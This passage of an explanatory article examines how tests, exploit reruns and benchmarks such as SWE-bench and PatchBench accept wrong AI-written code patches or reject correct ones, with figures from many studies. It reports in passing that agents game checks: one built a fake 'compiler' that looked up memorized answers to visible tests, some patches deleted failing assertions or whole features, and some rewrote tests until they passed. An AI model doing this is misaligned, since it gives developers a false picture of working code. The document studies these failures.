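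The 11 agents tested included the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest in automatic security repair. Each agent got the source code, the sanitizer's report, the exploit input, commands to rebuild the program and rerun the exploit, and explicit instructions to fix the root cause.

The researchers then checked each patch with many more inputs than the agent had used. They produced these by fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs. One fuzzer started from the exploit and followed its path through the program before branching off, while a conventional one searched more widely. Each ran for ten minutes per flaw. The first found a median of 33 new inputs that triggered the same flaw, and the second found a median of 4.

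From the results the researchers built two collections. The first holds inputs that trigger the flaw in the unpatched program but cause no error under the reference patch. The second holds benign inputs, which cause no memory error in either version. A patch had to pass four tests:

- No input in the first collection may cause a sanitizer error. The program may either process the input or refuse it.
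- No benign input may cause a sanitizer error.
- On every benign input, the program's output must match that of the program with the reference patch. The output may be a decoded value, a file or whatever else the program produces.
- Every unit test that passes with the reference patch must pass with the agent's patch too.

On average, the agents stopped the original exploit in 83.1% of tasks but passed the full validation in only 45.3%. Exploit replay therefore had a false discovery rate of about 45%, meaning that about 45% of the patches that stopped the original exploit failed the full validation. The extra exploit inputs account for a little under half of the drop in the pass rate, and the checks on ordinary behavior account for the rest.

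| Agent and model | Stops the original exploit | Stops all exploit inputs | Passes full validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

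(OpenHands is an open-source agent framework, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.)

Exploit replay also distorts the ranking of agents. OpenHands with GPT-5 ranks fourth of the 11 agents when only the original exploit is rerun but eighth under full validation, below OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which stopped far fewer exploits. Only four tasks separate the two under full validation (94 against 90), so another run might reverse their order. A more serious problem is that the top four agents' exploit scores, between 96.2% and 98.1%, are too close to separate them, although their validated scores differ by as much as 17 percentage points.

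The most common failure was an incomplete check added near the crash, which accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original exploit but failed validation. Other patches stopped the crash but damaged the program. Claude Code removed an overflow in assimp, a library for 3D models, by rewriting a loop, but the library then returned a different number of faces for the model. Buttercup, one of the contest systems, removed an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the entire block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections. Increasing the budget per task fivefold raised Codex's validated score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

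Shen, Li and colleagues chose flaws whose fixes lie off the crash stack, where a guard at the crash is most likely to be wrong, so the 45% is not the error rate for an ordinary mix of flaws. Their validation also accepts some bad patches. When they reviewed the accepted patches by hand, about 7% of those from Codex and from Atlantis, another contest system, left part of the root cause in place.

The design leaves a gap because it compares outputs only for benign inputs, and checks only that inputs that used to trigger the flaw no longer cause a memory error. The PHP patch that throws an error would pass both of those tests, because it changes only calls that used to crash. Of the four tests, only the unit tests could catch it, and only if they included something like the maintainer test.

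### Three generations of Claude

Le and colleagues' data show how the gap changes as models improve. The data cover 112 historical bugs from 84 projects, with 62 bugs in Go, 25 in Rust and 25 in C or C++. A patch must build, survive ten runs of the exploit, pass the existing tests and then pass the maintainer test. The ten runs are meant to catch intermittent flaws.

They ran three Claude models in the same open-source agent, OpenCode, with the same instructions.

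| Model | Stops the exploit | Passes existing tests | Passes maintainer test | Of patches that stop the exploit, share that fail the maintainer test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

One in three of Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the exploit still failed the maintainer test. The existing tests hardly helped, since at least 94.6% of each model's patches passed them.

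Over the whole period, the maintainer-test score rose by 17 points and the exploit score by 12.5. Le and colleagues write that the maintainer-test score improved much more slowly than the exploit score, which is true of the step from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5 but not of the whole period. The false discovery rate also fell, almost entirely in the last step. The size of that fall is uncertain because each model had one run with about a hundred accepted patches, and the newest model's training data may have included more of the historical fixes. Still, the figures give some reason to expect further improvement from later models, and they don't support the idea that models are only getting better at hiding symptoms.

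The result varied by language. With Sonnet 4.0, 23 of the 25 patches for C and C++ stopped the exploit, but only 9 passed the maintainer test. For Rust, 21 stopped the exploit and 14 passed the test. These samples are small, but memory errors in C may be easier to suppress with a guard.

In a further experiment, the researchers showed Sonnet 4.0 the exploit for each Go bug, which is a short, readable program. The number of patches that stopped the exploit rose from 43 to 59 out of 62, but the number that passed the maintainer test rose only from 26 to 30. The agent produced more correct patches, but also many more wrong ones that the exploit check accepted, so the check's false discovery rate rose from about 40% to 49%.

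These runs measure how well the agent can write a fix only if it can't look up an existing one. In separate runs of a different agent, Le and colleagues found cases where that agent had looked up the upstream fix.

### Could a maintainer test reject a good patch?

All of these error rates depend on the reference standard, and maintainer tests are an imperfect one. There is often more than one sensible way to handle a malformed input, but a test may accept only the one the maintainers chose. Some tests for libxml2, a library that reads XML files, compare error messages with stored text, so a patch that rejected a bad file with a differently worded message would fail. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some maintainer tests may be incomplete or too narrow, and treat a pass as evidence, not proof, that a patch matches the maintainers' intent.

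Yu and colleagues compared all 1,702 patches that passed the maintainer tests with the maintainers' own fixes. They judged 1,266 (74%) equivalent. Another 264 worked but were slower, used more memory or were harder to justify from the code. The remaining 172 (10%) bypassed a check without solving the problem, for example by deleting the assertion that failed or by reserving far more memory than the program needed.

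This comparison answers only part of the objection. The 264 patches show that a fix can pass without being a copy of the maintainers' fix, and the 172 show that the tests accept some wrong patches. But all 1,702 patches had passed, so finding out how many good patches the tests rejected would require examining the 1,250 failures.

The researchers also read those and sorted them by cause. The clearest errors were 680 cases in which the patch was in the right place but broke documented behavior, as the PHP patch did. In another 515 cases they recorded a wrong root cause because the patch changed a different function from the maintainers' fix. That is weaker evidence of an error, since a flaw can sometimes be repaired properly in more than one function. The last 55 cases were poor coding practice. In one of these, an overflow check in the compiler project LLVM itself relied on an overflow. C++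 leaves that overflow undefined, so a compiler may remove the check.

These counts give a rough range for the false discovery rate. The rate is 29% (852 of 2,952) if the tests were wrong about every patch in the last two groups, so that only the 680 patches and the 172 that got around a check were bad. It is 48% if every failure was a true error and the 172 are added. Both figures depend on the researchers' own judgement, but overly strict tests are unlikely to explain most of the problem.

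PatchBench tests wrongful rejection more directly, though for a different check, the comparison of outputs. Eighteen of Codex's patches failed only that check. Shen, Li and colleagues reviewed all 18 by hand and found that none fixed the flaw.

A correct patch can also be marked as a failure if the agent's test edits conflict with the maintainers'. For a bug in the Go web framework Fiber, an agent wrote a correct fix and, as instructed, added its own tests to an existing test file. The maintainer test changes the same file. The edits conflicted, so the evaluation software could not install the maintainer test and recorded a failure. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' version. Such conflicts affected about 32% of cases in one full run, so a benchmark without this precaution could reject many correct fixes.

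### When there is no maintainer test yet

A repair loop working on a new flaw has no reference patch and no maintainer test, because maintainers write the test with their own fix. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend maintainer tests for evaluating repair tools, not for use inside them. The loop can still generate more exploit inputs by fuzzing, which would have exposed many of the local guards in PatchBench, but it needs another way to determine how the patched program should behave.

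Shen, Li and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the unpatched one on benign inputs. This would catch a patch like Buttercup's, which deletes a working feature. The comparison works less well when the flaw also causes wrong results without a crash. In mruby, the unpatched program and the agent's patched version both mishandle the argument list when its first item is an array, so the agent's patch would pass on those inputs. The maintainers' fix would fail because its correct results differ from the unpatched program's.

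## Passing the project's test suite

In the security studies, many accepted patches failed the maintainers' tests, which served as a stricter standard. Most other research on program repair uses maintainer tests, together with the project's existing tests, to decide which patches to accept. Such a suite catches more wrong fixes than a rerun because it contains expected answers, but it still accepts many. Two studies of SWE-bench Verified estimated that about 11% and 20% of accepted patches are wrong. These suites also reject some correct fixes.

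### Two kinds of tests

A test suite is a collection of short programs, each of which runs a piece of the project and compares the result with an expected value. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and must pass on the new code. A pass-to-pass test passes on the old code and must keep passing, so it is a regression test. The shop might have one of each:

```python
def test_unrated_product():      # fail-to-pass
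    assert average_rating("kettle") is None

def test_rated_product():        # pass-to-pass
    assert average_rating("teapot") == 4.5
```

The None fix and the kettle fix pass both tests. The zero fix fails the first test because 0 is not `None`. The shop's developers had little reason to test a second unrated product, because they wrote the test to confirm their own fix, which treats all unrated products alike.

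A repair loop working on a new bug often has only regression tests. The broken program already passes those, so a patch that changes nothing passes them too.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request that someone posted on the code-hosting site GitHub. The benchmark pairs it with the pull request that resolved it, meaning the set of code and test changes that the maintainers merged. Grading works like this:

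1. The agent receives the issue text and the project's code as it stood before the pull request. It does not see the pull request's tests.
2. The agent returns a patch.
3. The grading software applies the patch to a copy of the old code and adds the pull request's changes to the test files.
4. It runs the test files that the pull request changed.
5. It reads the log and looks up the result of each test on the task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists.
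6. It counts the task as resolved only if every listed test passes.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped those with unclear issues or unfair tests.

Errors in parsing the test log can also make a result wrong. Wu and colleagues cite an audit in which correcting the log parser alone changed the results of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

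### When the suite has no test for the bug

*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a suite contains little more than regression tests. The researchers took 212 small commits (recorded code changes) from eight open-source C projects and asked three older or small models to make the same changes. The models were GPT-4o, Ministral 3 with 14 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion. Each model got the source file and the developers' description of the change, and had one attempt at each change. The researchers ran the project's tests where they could. Two doctoral students also compared every patch with the human version and traced its execution on inputs that trigger the bug.

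The result for FFmpeg, a large audio and video library, was the most lopsided. The researchers could test 56 of GPT-4o's 75 patches, and all 56 passed. The students judged only 10 of the 75 correct, so at least 46 of the 56 accepted patches (82%) were wrong. Another 18 patches used names that did not exist in the code and could not compile. That leaves 47 wrong patches that did compile, nearly all of which passed the tests:

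| What was wrong | GPT-4o patches for FFmpeg |
| --- | --- |
| The attempted fix did not solve the problem | 25 |
| The patch repaired only some of the faulty places | 12 |
| The model returned the code unchanged | 8 |
| The patch deleted unrelated code | 2 |

Such a mistake is easy to make. In another project, the data-structure library libhl, a function leaked memory in two places, and GPT-4o fixed only one of them.

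Across the seven projects with test suites, 124 of GPT-4o's patches passed, but the students judged only 60 of its patches for those projects correct. The false discovery rate was therefore at least 52%. Current models would have a much lower rate because they write more correct patches, but the test suites would be no better at catching their mistakes. Many of these commits did not include a new test, and a suite with no test for the bug accepts even an empty patch.

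A newer paper, *Done, But Still Working* (2026), covers 893 runs of an agent using Qwen3.6-27B. In 52% of the runs, the first tests the agent passed were in the module or file where the held-out tests belong. That is about the best choice an agent can make without seeing the held-out tests, yet 28% of the patches from these runs failed them. In another 21% of the runs, the agent had passed other tests from the project, and 40% of those patches failed the held-out tests.

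### Comparing accepted patches with the developers' own

SWE-bench has a fail-to-pass test for every task, so its accepted patches should be better than these. Wang and colleagues examined 877 accepted patches from three tools on SWE-bench Verified.

They began with step 4 of the grading, which skips every test file that the pull request did not change. When they ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) broke something that worked under the developers' own fix. For instance, one patch changed how the web framework Django encodes session data in an older format. The existing function for decoding that format could no longer read the result, and a test in a file that SWE-bench had not run caught the mismatch.

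To find errors that no existing test covered, they built PatchDiff, a program that searches for a test on which the two patches behave differently:

1. PatchDiff finds functions that either patch changes, or that call a changed function, and that the developers' tests call directly. It keeps up to ten, favoring those closest to the change.
2. It shows a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
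3. If a test fails with both patches, the model gets two chances to repair it.
4. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

The resulting test for the SymPy patch creates a point with an imaginary coordinate while automatic evaluation is off. Only the developers' version raises an error.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A difference is not necessarily an error, because the developers' fix may include a choice that the issue left open. Wang and colleagues therefore inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

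If the same share of all 260 was wrong, about 74 of them were wrong. Running all the developers' tests had exposed another 23 wrong patches for which PatchDiff found no difference. Together these make about 97 of 877, or 11%, which is the paper's estimate. This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of those were wrong, the false discovery rate would be 31%. The range is wide mostly because of vague issues, and more tests would not narrow it unless someone decided what the program should do.

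### Stronger tests on newer agents

The three tools in that study are now old. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 systems that led the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. GPT-5 wrote tests for code that the developers' fix affects and that existing tests might not reach. It then wrote subtly wrong variants of that fix, kept the ones that still passed, and wrote more tests to reject them.

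The stronger suites rejected 2,184 of the accepted patches, a false discovery rate of 19.8%. The leading system dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete. Most of the others used the wrong data type or mishandled a boundary value.

Many of the weak tests cover only the obvious case. In one Django task, Django has to send a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The developers' fix converts the password to a string. Twenty-five submitted patches leave out the conversion but still pass the test, because its password, `secret`, is already a string. They would fail with a numeric password. A lenient reviewer might still accept these patches, since the issue asked only for a new way to send the password.

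*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a different gap in a Django pull request that changed `escape()`, which makes text safe to display on a web page. The pull request's test checks only the output of `escape()`. The change also affects `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links, but no test runs `urlize()`, so a patch that omits the necessary change there still passes.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the added tests fitted only the developers' version. They rewrote or removed those tests before computing the 19.8%. If they had dropped the 53 tasks instead, the remaining tests would still have rejected 1,683 patches, or at least 15%. The estimates of 11% and 20% come from different systems and methods, so they don't show that newer agents make more undetected mistakes.

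### Test overfitting

Test overfitting occurs when code passes the tests that guided its writing but fails other tests of the same requirement. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) measured it for two older models on 449 SWE-bench Verified tasks in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, the conference version of the IBM study *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*. For each task, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the issue text, both using the same model. Among patches that passed the generated test, 50 of 229 (21.8%) from Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed held-out tests, as did 58 of 176 (33.0%) from GPT-4o. The study did not separate weak tests from weak patches, so some of these failures may be due to the generated tests.

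One task was to make Django's administration pages display stored data as JSON, a standard text format, instead of in Python's notation. The generated test checked only one small dictionary. The loop revised the patch until it passed that test, but the new version displayed a placeholder for any value it could not convert to JSON. The held-out test includes such a value and checks that its contents are displayed.

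In another experiment, the researchers gave the models the maintainers' fail-to-pass tests. Among the patches that passed them, 13 of 223 from Claude (5.8%) and 22 of 194 from GPT-4o (11.3%) broke regression tests. A loop therefore needs to run regression tests even when it has a good test for the bug.

Newer agents overfit too, at least on larger jobs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features but not the held-out tests, which combined several. For a database, the visible tests might try joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test would do both in one query. The written specification required both.

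The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the held-out ones. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and held-out pass rates grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps.

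Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means exploiting the score instead of doing the task. Some agents did this, including one that produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests. But a program written without cheating would show the same gap if its parts didn't work together. These figures are for failed tests in new software, so they can't be used as error rates for patches, most of which are far smaller.

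### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) looked mainly for correct patches that fail the tests, whereas the studies discussed so far looked for wrong patches that pass. The company audited the 138 of the 500 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found.

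They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of one particular solution. For example, a task for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, requires diagrams that include type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name is not in the task description. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test can run.

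In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task description left out. For example, one SymPy pull request resolved three issues with the same function, but the task describes only one of them. OpenAI's models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

A model can pass an overly strict test if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, a Django test depends on a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not require. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from later versions of Django.

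Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, extended the search to all 500 tasks. They gave two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's issue and tests, and had them judge whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that failed the tests. Among tasks with known answers, the two models flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of the full benchmark.

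In one of the flagged tasks, a Django date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the field to return exactly `0-0-0`. A patch that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the tests on the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed patches from 30 leading systems, and 61% now passed. Some of the patches that passed are probably wrong, because loosening a test can also let bad patches through. When they made Claude loosen the tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches for those tasks also passed.

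### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

After its February audit, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Its public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages, each with a longer description of what the tests require. In July 2026, the company withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter had examined the instructions, tests and earlier attempts for all 731 tasks and marked 286 as suspect. Two groups then reviewed those 286 separately. In one review, Codex agents explored the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final judgment. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task. The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), which OpenAI summarizes as about 30%. The flaws fell mainly into four categories:

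| Flaw | Effect on grading |
| --- | --- |
| Overly strict tests | Correct patches fail over details that the task left open |
| Underspecified prompt | Patches fail for lacking something the agent could not have inferred |
| Misleading prompt | Patches that follow the instructions fail |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete patches pass |

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which were the main flaw in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Weak tests are probably harder to notice than strict ones. Reviewers can examine the patches that a strict test rejected, but if they suspect a test is weak, they have to think of a wrong patch that would pass it.

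Two tasks from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, show that tests can reject correct patches and accept faulty ones. One task adds an operator that should return true when a value is absent from a list. The original developers mistakenly made it behave like the opposite operator, and the benchmark copied their tests. One test checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expects "false". It therefore rejects a correct patch and accepts one that repeats the developers' bug. The developers later fixed the bug.

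*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the other task, which is to add a cache that stores recent results so the program doesn't have to fetch them again. The tests cover only what happens when the cache fails, so a version that never stores or finds anything passes them all.

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. They classed 141 of these as having unstated requirements and 34 as having insufficient tests. The largest group, 247 tasks, had defects in the grading software or the environment, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary. In the revised benchmark of 642 tasks, the developers' fix passes the tests for every task and an empty patch passes for none. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the tasks. Some of its passing patches may still be wrong, because the researchers removed the weak tests they found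 but added almost no new ones.

### From flawed tasks to error rates

OpenAI's 30% is a share of tasks, while a false-positive rate is the share of wrong patches that pass. A task with a weak test causes no false positives if every agent solves it properly, but many if most agents get it wrong. An overly strict test causes no false negatives if every agent makes the choice it requires. Three of OpenAI's four categories mainly cause correct patches to fail, so most of the 30% concerns false negatives.

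*SWE-ABS* contains an example of this confusion. It reports a "false-negative rate" of 10.6% for the strengthened tests, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is the 53 faulty tasks divided by 500. Nobody counted how many correct patches those tests would have rejected.

OpenAI's February audit is also limited because it selected tasks that o3 often failed. Overly strict tests cause failures, so they are common in such a sample. This effect is strong in Aggarwal and Hu's results, where their models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 systems solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% solved. The 59.4% therefore doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it does set a minimum, since 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500.

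The audit provides even less evidence about wrong patches that pass. A weak test makes a task easier to pass, so the task is less likely to appear in a sample of failures. Finding false positives requires examining patches that the suite accepted, as Wang and colleagues and Yu, Cao and colleagues did.

Combining two of these studies gives a rough idea of the actual rates. Thirty systems with 500 tasks each make 15,000 attempts, of which SWE-bench Verified accepted 11,041. Suppose that the 2,184 patches rejected by the strengthened tests were wrong, and that the roughly 1,330 that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests were correct:

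| | Suite accepted | Suite rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct patch | 8,857 | about 1,330 |
| Wrong or missing patch | 2,184 | about 2,630 |

On these figures, the suites rejected 13% of correct patches (the false-negative rate) and accepted 45% of wrong ones (the false-positive rate). Only 20% of accepted patches were wrong, because these systems wrote correct patches about two thirds of the time. If all 1,330 were wrong, the false-positive rate would still be 36%.

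The calculation assumes that both studies used the same 30 systems, which may not be quite true, and that the strengthened tests gave no wrong results. It also leaves out working patches that maintainers would not merge. Researchers who use SWE-bench results as the right answers when testing language-model graders carry the suites' errors into their own measurements.

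## Tests written by the model that wrote the fix

Unlike SWE-bench tasks, most new bugs come without a test that exposes them. In *SBEST* (2024), only 2 of 60 crash reports and 16 of 157 other bug reports had one. *iFixR* (2019) explains that if a test could have triggered the bug, the project's automatic test runs would probably have caught it before release. Research benchmarks can hide this problem. Defects4J, a widely used collection of Java bugs, includes tests that expose each bug, but developers created 55% of those tests after the bug report, according to *Back to the Future! Studying Data Cleanness in Defects4J* (2023).

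An unattended loop therefore often has the model write a reproduction test, which is a fail-to-pass test based on the bug report. Some models write tests without being told to. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined six models using the same simple agent on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 created test files for 2.4% of the tasks and MiniMax M2 for 98.6%.

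### How one misreading gets into both

A loop that writes its own test typically works like this:

1. The model reads the bug report and decides what the program should do.
2. The model writes a test with an input and an expected result.
3. The loop runs the test on the old code, where it should fail.
4. The model writes a fix.
5. The loop runs the test on the new code, where it should pass.

A misreading in step 1 affects both the test in step 2 and the fix in step 4. Suppose the report about the kettle says only that the page crashes when a product has no ratings. The model decides that the average of no ratings is 0, and writes this test:

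```python
def test_unrated_product():
    assert average_rating("kettle") == 0
```

The test fails on the old code, which divides by zero, and passes with the fix that returns zero. Both runs give the expected result, so the loop returns a wrong fix. The fix that returns None would fail the same test.

If the model writes the test after the code, it can also copy the expected result from the code. Zilberfeld (2026), in *Why AI Unit Tests Pass But Code Is Broken*, gives an example, shown here with shorter names:

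```python
def expired(month, year, today):
    return date(year, month, 1) < today
```

Zilberfeld had a model generate tests for a function that checks whether a credit card has expired. A card is valid until the end of its expiry month, but the function treats it as expired from the second day of that month. One generated test takes a card that expires in September 2026, sets the date to September 16, and expects `True` (expired) instead of the correct `False`. This expected value matches what the faulty code returns, so the test passes with the bug and fails once someone fixes it.

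### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose the fix is wrong 20% of the time, and so is the test. Suppose also that a correct test rejects every wrong fix, and that a wrong test accepts a wrong fix only if both contain the same mistake. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, so a wrong fix is accepted in at most 4% of cases. Both are right in 64%, so at most 4 of every 68 accepted fixes, or about 6%, are wrong.

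If the fix and the test are always wrong together and in the same way, the loop accepts every fix, including the 20% that are wrong, just as it would without a test.

Measured errors fall between these extremes. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), an agent running GPT-5-mini wrote a fix and a test together for each of 433 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The fix failed the maintainers' tests in 38.3% of tasks. The agent's test was wrong in 27.7%, meaning that it passed on the old code or failed with the maintainers' fix. If these errors were independent, the fix and the test would both have been wrong in 10.6% of tasks, but both were wrong in 19.9%.

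The paper attributes the excess to a shared misreading of the issue. That probably explains part of it, but difficult tasks would produce some of the excess even if two unrelated people wrote the fix and the test. SWE-bench's overly strict tests may add more, because a model that interprets a vague issue in a sensible way the tests don't allow can have both its fix and its test marked wrong.

A wrong fix can also pass a test that is too weak, even if the fix and the test share no mistake. In 80 of the 433 tasks, the agent's test failed on the old code and passed with the maintainers' fix, but it also passed with the agent's own wrong fix, so the agent stopped. One weak test in the paper was for a bug in SymPy, which printed some fractions without the brackets their denominators needed. The test checks only that the output differs from the known wrong text, so it accepts other wrong outputs.

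### How often models catch their own mistakes

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how well five models test their own faulty code. Each model wrote ten solutions per task for a large set of small Python tasks. For each task, the researchers kept the wrong solution that was hardest to catch, excluding any that simply crashed. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation, after its faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation where it saw only the task description.

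The tests ran more than 95% of the lines of code either way, so the difference was probably in the expected values. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to check its tests afterward, did not make up for having seen the code.

A related study, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026), evaluates a test's inputs separately from its expected values. The researchers collected 6,066 faulty programs from the same five models. On average, the inputs in the model-written tests made 32% to 39% of these programs give a different result from the reference solution, depending on how the researchers selected the tests. But the tests detected only 1% to 2% of the faults, because in roughly 19 of 20 cases where the input exposed a fault, the expected value was wrong or too weak to catch it.

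The difference between 14% and 2% is partly because these faults were harder. The test-writing tool may also have contributed. Konstantinou and colleagues had modified it to repair only tests that did not compile, whereas Hamidi and colleagues used its default settings, which may also rewrite failing tests. Rewriting a failing test until it passes removes the evidence of a fault. The loop that Ahmed and Shinnar describe has the same risk, because its model may revise the test instead of the fix.

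Hamidi and colleagues hid the code from a model, gave it only the task description and an input known to expose the fault, and had it supply the expected result. Fault detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, but the gain appeared in only one of the three groups of tests they compared.

In repair, the model at least has a bug report identifying the old behavior as wrong, so these rates may not carry over. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) examined 994 reproduction tests written from real issues by two tools running on two small OpenAI models. Of these, 435 were invalid. More than half of the failures were mechanical, such as a broken test environment or a wrong library call. A loop can often detect mechanical failures because the test never passes, even with a good fix.

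In another 77 tests (8% of the total), the model checked for the wrong thing or misunderstood the requirement. One issue in the astronomy library Astropy involved an error raised when identifying a file type. The model's test accepted only an empty list, although a list of valid file formats could also be right. Such a test can lead the loop to a wrong fix.

Tests that agents add to real projects often don't increase coverage of the changed code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that among pull requests containing both code and tests, only 35.9% in Java and 22.5% in Python included tests that ran changed code the existing tests had missed.

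This may help explain why writing tests makes little difference to the number of issues solved. Chen and colleagues asked two models to write new test files and two others not to. GPT-5.2 solved 359 of 500 issues both with and without the request, although 27 issues were solved only with it and another 27 only without it. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer issues when told not to write tests, and DeepSeek v3.2 solved 9 fewer. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a loss of several percentage points.

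Many of these files check very little automatically. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 5 statements that checked a condition and 20 that printed a value. When a test only prints a value, the model has to read the output and decide whether it is correct.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

A model-written test can reject a correct fix. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) turned records of developers working with coding agents into 242 benchmark tasks. In 57.9% of the tasks, the developers' own change had not modified any test files, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write new tests for every task.

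They then refined the tests in two stages. In the first, the tests had to pass with the developers' change and fail on both the old code and versions of the change deliberately altered to break one requirement. In the second, an agent that could not see the tests attempted the task. The test-writing model read the agent's patch, judged whether it was correct, and revised the tests if their result differed from its judgment.

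To measure the effect, Lu and colleagues took 30 tasks where refinement had changed the tests and ran patches from two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.5, against both the original and refined tests. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, labeled each patch as correct or incorrect. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Solver and tests | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches accepted | False discovery rate |
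| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terra, first draft | 34 of 50 (68.0%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | 3 of 19 (16%) |
| Terra, refined | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 9 of 37 (24.3%) | 9 of 42 (21%) |
| GPT-5.5, first draft | 38 of 47 (80.9%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |
| GPT-5.5, refined | 23 of 47 (48.9%) | 12 of 40 (30.0%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Refinement cut the false-negative rate by 34.0 percentage points for Terra and 32.0 for GPT-5.5, but raised the false-positive rate by 16.2 and 17.5 points. Someone who used only the accepted patches would still have been better off, because more than twice as many correct patches were accepted and the share of accepted patches that were wrong hardly changed.

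The first drafts probably look worse here than they were across all 242 tasks, because the sample includes only tasks whose tests needed changing. The labels may also contain errors, and each rate is based on about 40 to 50 patches, so a few wrong labels would change it noticeably.

The first drafts were often too strict because they required details of the developers' change that the task had not asked for. A test written after a model's own fix can be just as strict, but nobody may notice until someone rewrites the code, because the model's fix always has the details the test requires.

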